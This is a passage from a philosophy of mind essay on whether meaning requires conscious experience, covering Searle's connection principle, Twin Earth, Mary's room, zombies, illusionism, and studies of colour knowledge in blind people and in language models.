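John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument relied on his not being conscious of any meaning in the characters, explained such beliefs with his connection principle. He observed that people always represent a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies and Clark Kent doesn't, although they are the same man. Searle argued that only consciousness, not unconscious brain processes or behaviour, can determine which way someone represents a thing. He concluded that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to produce conscious states. The sleeping doctor's belief has content because she would think that burns need cooling if someone woke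 her and asked.

Searle's argument depends on the claim that only consciousness can separate the two ways of representing Superman. A newspaper's computer could keep one file on Superman and another on Clark Kent, and add a report of a rescue to the first but not the second. It would then already have something like two ways of representing one man. Searle can reply that the files mean something only to the journalists, but he needs a reason for this that doesn't assume his conclusion.

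Dispositions to have conscious thoughts also don't always match what people believe. Christopher Peacocke objected that a state might produce the right conscious thoughts but not the right behaviour. For example, a manager might consciously and sincerely think that women and men are equally able, yet always give the harder work to men. We would naturally say that he has an unconscious sexist belief.

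TN's representation of the barrier is a harder test. After the damage to his visual cortex, it probably couldn't become a conscious visual state, so by Searle's principle it had no content. Mendelovici and others accept this kind of result, but say that scientists can usefully treat such states as if they represented things, since everyone agrees about what the states do. Uriah Kriegel says the states do have content, because a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would ascribe it to them. This makes their meaning depend on an outside interpreter, even if only a possible one, which is what Harnad wanted grounding to avoid.

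Coleman would keep the link between meaning and mental qualities but allow the qualities to exist unconsciously. He reasons that mental qualities make mental states about things, and some mental states are unconscious, so some mental qualities must be unconscious too. Strawson objects that such a quality can't exist without consciousness, any more than a bend in a branch can exist without the branch, and Coleman replies that things other than branches can bend. Pitt also thinks certain cases of blindsight give good reason to believe in unconscious qualities. But if TN's representation got its meaning from a quality he didn't feel, meaning doesn't require experience.

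### Twin Earth

On Putnam's imaginary planet, Twin Earth, someone can share all of an Earth person's associations with water and still be thinking about a different liquid. If the two people's experiences are also the same, how their thoughts feel can't determine what the thoughts are about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version with people. Alice and Twin Alice have always had exactly the same experiences, and each has a brother called Bob. Suppose Alice's brother is happy and Twin Alice's is miserable. When both think "Bob is happy", their thoughts feel the same, but Alice's is true and Twin Alice's is false.

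Siewert, Kriegel and Katalin Farkas have argued that the two thoughts still have the same content, roughly that the person called Bob around here is happy. Whether this content is true depends on the surroundings, as "it's raining here" can be true in Glasgow and false in Cairo. Horgan, Tienson and Brian Loar instead give each thought two contents. The first comes from experience and is the same for both women, while the second also depends on their surroundings and involves one particular Bob. Pitt rejects the externalist conclusion altogether.

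The two-content reply seems the most natural, but it gives up part of the original idea, because experience would contribute to meaning without producing all of it. On this reply, how Alice's thought feels helps determine which connections to the world matter, and those connections determine which man she is thinking about. If the first content is about whoever people around here call Bob, it also depends on Alice having thoughts about names and other people, and it is far from clear that those thoughts are just feelings.

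### Would the maze agent's map mean anything?

If the strong version is right and the maze agent feels nothing, its table isn't about the maze. The table would still do more than the copy on the wall, but it wouldn't have any more meaning. The five links would then not be enough for either meaning or experience, and it would be wrong to call the agent's table a representation, as the first claim does.

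The strong version also has the odd consequence that the five links in the second claim don't make a representation an experience. If every real representation is felt, then one with all five links must be an experience, but it would be an experience without them too.

This dispute is partly about words. Strawson, in *‘Mental’*, describes a machine that sorts circles from squares by letting them fall through holes of the right shape, and a living creature that sorts them by sight without having any experience. He thinks only beings with experiences have mental properties, but says he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". He adds that it may be just a matter of convenience which other properties of such beings we call mental.

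The dispute is about more than words, because we need to explain the agent's mistakes. When someone swaps the boxes overnight, the hungry agent turns left and finds water instead of food. It would also miss the food if its table were right but a wheel jammed. To explain the difference, we have to say that in the first case the table is wrong about the maze. Mendelovici could say that the agent merely behaves as if its table were wrong. But the explanation works just as well whether or not the agent feels anything, which is a good reason to think the table has some kind of content.

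That content is cruder than the doctor's. The links don't determine whether the agent's entry stands for food, for the box or for whatever ends its hunger, and the agent would find its way equally well whichever it stood for. The doctor can consider the three possibilities separately and ask which one she means. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality think she can do this because each thought feels different to her, while their critics think her language and her other concepts are enough to explain it.

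## What does a complete description of an internal map leave out?

A complete description of the maze agent, including its table, its needs and its learning rule, fits on one sheet of paper. Someone who understood it could work out how the agent would behave in any situation. A complete description of a person's brain would be far longer. Many philosophers think it would still leave out what it is like to be that person, while others think it would only seem to leave something out.

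### Mary in the black-and-white room

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, imagines a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes, then removes the blindfold and asks him to sort them again, he makes the same two groups. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and to him they are as different as yellow and blue. Jackson argues that we could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour looks like.

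He then makes the same point about an ordinary colour. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books and television, including which wavelengths reach the eye from a clear sky and how the brain's response leads someone to say that the sky is blue. In a 1986 version, which appears in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), she also knows all the functional roles, so she could say exactly how seeing red changes what people expect, remember, notice, value and do. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

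Jackson's argument is against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical.

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. She couldn't have worked out this fact from the physical facts by reasoning alone.
4. If physicalism were true, she could have worked out every fact that way.
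5. Therefore physicalism is false.

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He imagines people trying to fool her with a blue banana. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she could scan her own brain, recognise the response that people have to blue things, and see through the trick. Dennett thinks we underestimate how much someone could do if they knew every physical fact. But Mary has to see the banana before she can scan her response to it, so the story shows that she could name its colour but leaves open whether she already knew how it would look.

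Other physicalists reject the fourth premise. They point out that water is H₂O, yet nobody can tell by reasoning alone that if H₂O covers most of the planet, water does. Jackson replied in 1995 that this is because the physical description is incomplete. If we add that H₂O fills the lakes, looks clear and has little taste, the conclusion follows. Mary has the complete physical description, so she should be able to draw every conclusion that follows from it. This reply works for water because we think of water as whatever fills the lakes and looks clear, but it is much less obvious that we think of the look of red as whatever plays a certain role.

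### Does she learn a fact?

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains only abilities. Lewis (1983), in his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, considers someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. No lesson in chemistry or physiology will teach them what it tastes like. If they try some, they become able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In Lewis's view, knowing what the taste is like consists only of having such abilities.

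Lewis compares people to a machine that can store descriptions and reason from them, and can also recognise a pattern by making a template when someone shows it the pattern. Such a machine might not be able to make a template from a description. It could then have all the information about a pattern it had never been shown and still be unable to recognise it. Mary could be in the same position, and this wouldn't threaten physicalism, because even complete information may not give someone an ability, such as riding a bicycle.

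Brian Loar objected that what Mary learns can be part of a longer thought, such as "if seeing red is like this, then seeing green isn't", but an ability can't be the first half of an "if" sentence. Some philosophers also argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge that something is so. A cyclist, for example, knows that riding like this is a way to stay upright. Stoljar discusses this objection in *Lewis on materialism and experience*.

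These objections may rest on a misreading of Lewis. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, points out that almost everyone takes Lewis to exclude factual knowledge, although Lewis uses "information" in a special sense. In the 1983 postscript, it means what rules out possibilities that were open before. So Lewis could perhaps agree that Mary now knows that seeing red is like this, as long as her knowledge doesn't rule out any way the world might have been. That would bring his view much closer to the idea that she has learned an old fact in a new form.

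Earl Conee suggested instead that Mary becomes acquainted with the look of red, much as someone who knows every fact in the guidebooks becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it. Everyone already agreed that Mary has a new experience, so calling that experience "acquaintance" adds nothing. If acquaintance is a kind of knowledge, Conee needs to show that it contains no new fact.

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. He came to think that seeing red is representing things as red in a rich and immediate way, in a state with the right functional role. On this view, redness is a property that the experience represents the tomato as having, and Mary mistakes it for a property of the experience itself. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson compares this with the theory that moving is just being in different places at different times. If that is all motion is in our world, someone who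 knew where everything was at every moment could deduce what was moving, and he thinks the redness of red can likewise be deduced from enough physical facts. He now agrees with Lewis about what Mary gains. His change of mind doesn't settle the matter, because we can still ask whether Mary knew, in her room, what it is like to represent something as red in that rich and immediate way.

### An old fact in a new form

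If Lois Lane finds out that Clark Kent can fly, she learns something, although she already knew this fact about him under the name Superman. Loar, David Papineau and others think that Mary learns something in the same way. In her room she has a scientific concept of the brain state people are in when they see red. When she sees the tomato, she gains a second concept of that state, a phenomenal concept, which people normally get by having the experience.

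Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the concept of a cactus held by someone who can recognise the plant as "one of those" but knows no botany. A botanist has a different concept of the same plant. Papineau first proposed that a phenomenal concept contains an example of what it refers to, as if someone thought "the experience: —" and filled the gap with the experience or an imagined copy of it. But Mary can truly think "I'm not having that experience now" when she is neither having the experience nor imagining it. Papineau therefore revised his account in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, where he models phenomenal concepts on perceptual ones, which he describes as stored sensory templates. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird forms a template and later attaches information to it, such as that the bird sings well.

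Papineau also uses phenomenal concepts to explain why a description of the brain seems to leave feelings out. Thinking about pain with a phenomenal concept activates something a little like pain, whereas thinking about nerve cells doesn't. This difference makes it easy to infer, mistakenly, that the thought about nerve cells can't be about the feeling. A thought can be about something without producing it. Thinking about measles doesn't give anyone measles, and the doctor who reads about a burn on a chart is thinking about pain even though her hand doesn't hurt.

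In *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, Polcyn objects that Loar never explains why two such different concepts should refer to one thing. A physicalist can say that identities don't need explaining, since there is no reason why Superman is Clark Kent. But we can at least explain how one man came to have two names and why Lois Lane didn't realise both were his. The physicalist needs a similar explanation for brain states and feelings.

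### What people blind from birth know about colour

The closest real case to Mary may be Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who was born without colour vision. He wrote in 1990 that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour didn't help him understand what colours are really like. He knew far less than Mary, but his case fits Jackson's intuition.

People blind from birth provide more systematic evidence about what someone can learn from words. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people blind from early in life to judge how similar various colours were, and their answers produced roughly the same colour circle as sighted people's.

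In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, knew about how animals look. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed about everything except colour, though there were smaller differences. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

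The result for colour was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of these properties to describe. If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Their mistakes suggested that they often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For instance, they tended to judge that bats had the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

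In a later study, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood just as well how colour works. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour more often than two cars, because a banana's colour is natural while people choose the colour of a car. Blind people extended this reasoning to objects they had never heard of. An earlier study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues suggests that colour is nevertheless less salient to blind people. Most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when they sorted the foods into groups.

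Xiaoying Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the brain holds colour knowledge in two forms. They tested whether fruits and vegetables with more similar colours evoked more similar brain activity. In sighted people, they did so in areas involved in seeing colour. In both sighted and blind people, they did so in a region near the front of the left temporal lobe, which can apparently store colour knowledge without sight.

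Comparisons between blind and sighted people need care because blindness changes the brain. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the region that normally handles vision responds to language in people blind from birth, who may even understand complicated sentences better than sighted people. But experiments with sighted animals also suggest that some colour knowledge is sensory. In *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) showed monkeys grey pictures of familiar foods. Activity in the monkeys' colour areas resembled their response to the food's usual colour, so a grey strawberry produced a pattern like the one for red. In people, language also seems to contribute. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* studied 33 stroke patients and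 found that damage to the pathway between a language region and the visual cortex weakened the representation of objects' usual colours.

Words and reasoning can teach people facts about colours, which colours are similar, and a theory of why things have the colours they do. If the look of scarlet were only its place in a quality space, a blind person who learned the whole space should know how scarlet looks, and very few people think they would. A defender of quality spaces can reply that knowing a set of relations isn't the same as having sensory states that stand in them. This seems right, and it also explains why Mary would still gain something by leaving her room even if the look of scarlet were entirely a matter of structure.

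### Colour learned from text alone

Language models take the experiment further, because some have learned only from text. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave such models a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, then asked the models to name the colours for other codes. Small models did badly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could often name colours it had been given no examples of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites their work as evidence that the space in which a model represents words may reflect visual relations between colours as well as the structure of language.

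By 2024, Genji Kawakita and colleagues had made a stricter comparison. They collected judgments from people and GPT models of how similar 93 colours were to one another, then removed the labels and used a computer to search for the best match between the two sets of distances. GPT-4's colours matched those of people with ordinary colour vision very well, and GPT-3.5's matched somewhat less well. Like Lässig's attempt to identify digits by their relations alone, the method is limited because the computer only had to pair colours with colours. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so its success isn't a pure test of what a model can learn from text.

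Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) studied more than colour. They asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. The models' ratings matched people's best on scales that had little to do with the senses, less well on sensory scales, and worst on movement scales. Models trained on images as well as text did better on the visual scales. These results are roughly what we would expect if text contains much of the structure of sensory experience but not all of it.

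A model may use more or less of this structure depending on what it is doing. Also in 2025, Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and colleagues found that telling a text-trained model to imagine seeing something made its internal representations more like those of a network trained on images, while telling it to imagine hearing something made them more like those of a network trained on sound.

None of this shows that the models experience colour. Sighted people wrote the text and recorded in it how colours relate to one another, so a model can recover those relations for the same reason that Marmor's blind participants could. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such representations are about colours at all, which is a separate question from whether anything looks red to the model. A model's own reports don't help settle this either, because it was trained on many descriptions of seeing red and would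 probably produce similar ones whether or not it experienced anything.

The results show that a system can have much of the structure of human colour judgments without ever having received light from a coloured surface. They don't show that the models lack experience, either. Anyone who thinks this structure is enough for colour experience must either accept that such a model has some, or say what else is needed.

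### Why does it feel like anything?

Joseph Levine gave this problem its usual name, the explanatory gap, in 1983. When scientists discovered that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, they could explain everything heat does, such as making the gas expand. If they also discovered that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, they could explain why someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away and avoids the pan afterwards. But as Tye puts it in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, we could still sensibly ask why those physical states feel the way they do, and why they feel any way at all.

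David Chalmers thinks the gap will remain however much science progresses. He argues that physical descriptions tell us only how things are arranged and what they do, and that we can deduce only more facts of the same kind from them. If we know how water molecules attract one another, we can work out that water flows and boils, because flowing and boiling are things that water does. Similarly, we can deduce from the maze agent's table that it will go left when it is hungry. But we can't deduce that a burn hurts, even from a complete account of the five links in a human brain, because that isn't a fact about how things are arranged or what they do.

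Papineau describes how Chalmers contrasts consciousness with problems that science can solve. Biologists could explain genes because they started with a concept of what genes do, and then looked for whatever did it. If our concept of pain were also a concept of what pain does, we could explain pain the same way. Lewis believed that it was. He held that a theory of what makes a state pain is automatically a theory of how the state feels, because having pain and feeling pain are the same thing. The argument about structure and function therefore depends on denying that a feeling is a functional role, which most people find easy to do.

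Chalmers also asks us to imagine a philosophical zombie, which is physically identical to a conscious person and behaves in exactly the same way, but has no experiences. He argues that if we can imagine this without contradiction, then a world could exist that was physically just like ours but contained no experience. The physical facts would then not guarantee any experience, and physicalism would be false.

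Physicalists usually attack the step from what we can imagine to what is possible. People could once easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water is impossible. Saul Kripke pointed out that pain differs from this example. Someone who thinks they are imagining water without H₂O is really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water. But someone who thinks they are imagining pain without nerve activity can't really be imagining something else that feels like pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

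Physicalists answer this with phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use to think about our feelings. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* argues that these concepts have no logical connection to physical ones, so however much physical information we had, we could always think that all of it might be true while the feeling was absent. We could therefore imagine zombies even if they were impossible, and feel that there was a gap between the physical facts and experience even if there were none in the world.

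### Chalmers's dilemma

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that this answer fails whatever special feature it attributes to phenomenal concepts. He asks whether we can imagine zombies that lack the feature.

Suppose we can. The feature might be, for example, that the concepts put people directly in touch with what their experiences are like. Then the physical facts don't explain why people have such concepts, for the same reason that they don't explain experience, and the physicalist still has an equally large explanatory gap, now about concepts instead of experiences.

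Suppose instead that we can't, because the feature is something like an ability to recognise one's own brain states. Then zombies have the feature too. But Chalmers thinks that when Mary's zombie twin sees the tomato, it becomes able to sort red things and to think "I am in this state now" without discovering anything like what Mary discovers. He compares the twin to an imaginary yogi who can recognise his own brain states directly although they have no feel. The yogi would learn only that this state is this state when he entered a new one. If Mary and her twin both have the feature, it can't explain what only Mary learns.

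Papineau doesn't think either alternative is a problem. He says that if we think about phenomenal concepts by using phenomenal concepts, we should expect a gap there too, and whatever explains the original gap will also explain the new one. Chalmers thinks this is circular. Papineau also thinks that Mary's twin would learn the same sort of thing as Mary, and that zombie philosophers would complain that neuroscience leaves something out. We imagine that zombies have no inner life, but if physicalism is true they are impossible, so we can't learn anything about ourselves by imagining them. Murillo-Lara questions the comparison with zombies in another way. Zombies can't have a kind of mental state that we have, so if sharing our position requires all our psychological attributes, it is no surprise that they don't share it.

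Papineau's answer is consistent, and it shows that a physicalist can expect people to find zombies imaginable. But it assumes physicalism in order to rule zombies out, so it wouldn't persuade anyone who wasn't already a physicalist. The reason for accepting physicalism has to come from elsewhere, mainly the success of physical explanations of everything else, including everything people do.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, holds that physics describes only structure and function, and that there is more to matter than these. Something must have the structure, and on this view it is experience or some simpler ingredient of experience. Mary's lectures covered only how things are related and what they do, so they couldn't have taught her about it. The view makes experience part of the physical world, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it should be called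 physicalism. Its proponents also have to explain how the ingredients in billions of particles combine into one person's pain, and nobody has done so.

### Is experience an illusion?

Mary's zombie twin, whose brain works exactly like hers but who has no experience, would also gasp at the tomato and say that no lecture had prepared it for this. The same physical causes produce both reactions, and none of those causes is an experience. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experience is something over and above the physical, because experience apparently plays no part in making people say that it is.

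Illusionists such as Dennett and Keith Frankish conclude that we should stop looking for the extra thing. They deny that experiences have private, indescribable qualities, and think we should instead explain why people are so sure that they do. In a 1988 article, Dennett described two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy the coffee they have tasted for years. One says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed, while the other says his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him. Dennett argues that neither could tell by introspection whether he was right. If a taster directly knew a quality of the taste that was separate from his reactions to it, he ought to be able to tell.

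A sceptic could answer that the tasters have only forgotten how the coffee used to taste, and that someone drinking coffee now doesn't have to rely on memory. Dennett's example is better evidence that people's knowledge of their experiences is imperfect than that the experiences don't exist.

Frankish thinks the illusion comes from how the brain represents itself, and simplified self-models such as Graziano's attention schema are one possible source. A version of the maze agent shows how the illusion might start. Suppose the agent has a camera, and the part that produces its reports can detect whether two camera states match but can't read the numbers in them. If we asked what the junction looked like, the agent could report only that it looked "like that" and different from the left arm. It would represent its own state as having a quality it couldn't describe, although the state is just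 a list of numbers. On Frankish's view, people are in a much more complicated version of this situation, with memories, emotions and desires attached to every such state.

John Searle objected that experience can't be an illusion. A straight stick can look bent in water, but someone who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. The stick's bent look is also an experience, so it is hard to see how anyone could have an illusion without having an experience. Frankish replies that "seem" doesn't have to mean "feel". A faulty fuel gauge can read full when the tank is empty, without feeling anything, and a brain can likewise misrepresent its own states as having qualities they lack. Frankish thinks feeling pain is nothing more than representing oneself in this way and reacting accordingly. Rosenthal's theory also relied on the word "seem", but he was trying to explain how pain comes to be felt.

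This answers Searle, but Chalmers argues that if illusionism implies that nobody feels pain, we should reject illusionism. Someone who burns their hand is more certain that it hurts than of any philosophical theory. Frankish would reply that illusionism doesn't imply this. On his view, the person really is injured and distressed, and wants it to stop. He denies only that there is also a raw quality of hurting that the person is reacting to, but for most people that quality is the reason the burn is bad.

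François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, has pointed out another difficulty. Someone who measures two lines and finds them equal can easily accept that one only looks longer, but hardly anyone can so easily accept that a burn only seems to hurt. An illusionist has to explain why this illusion is so much harder to doubt than any other. Perhaps the brain has no other way of representing its own pains, so people have nothing to compare them with. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require a much more detailed account of self-representation.
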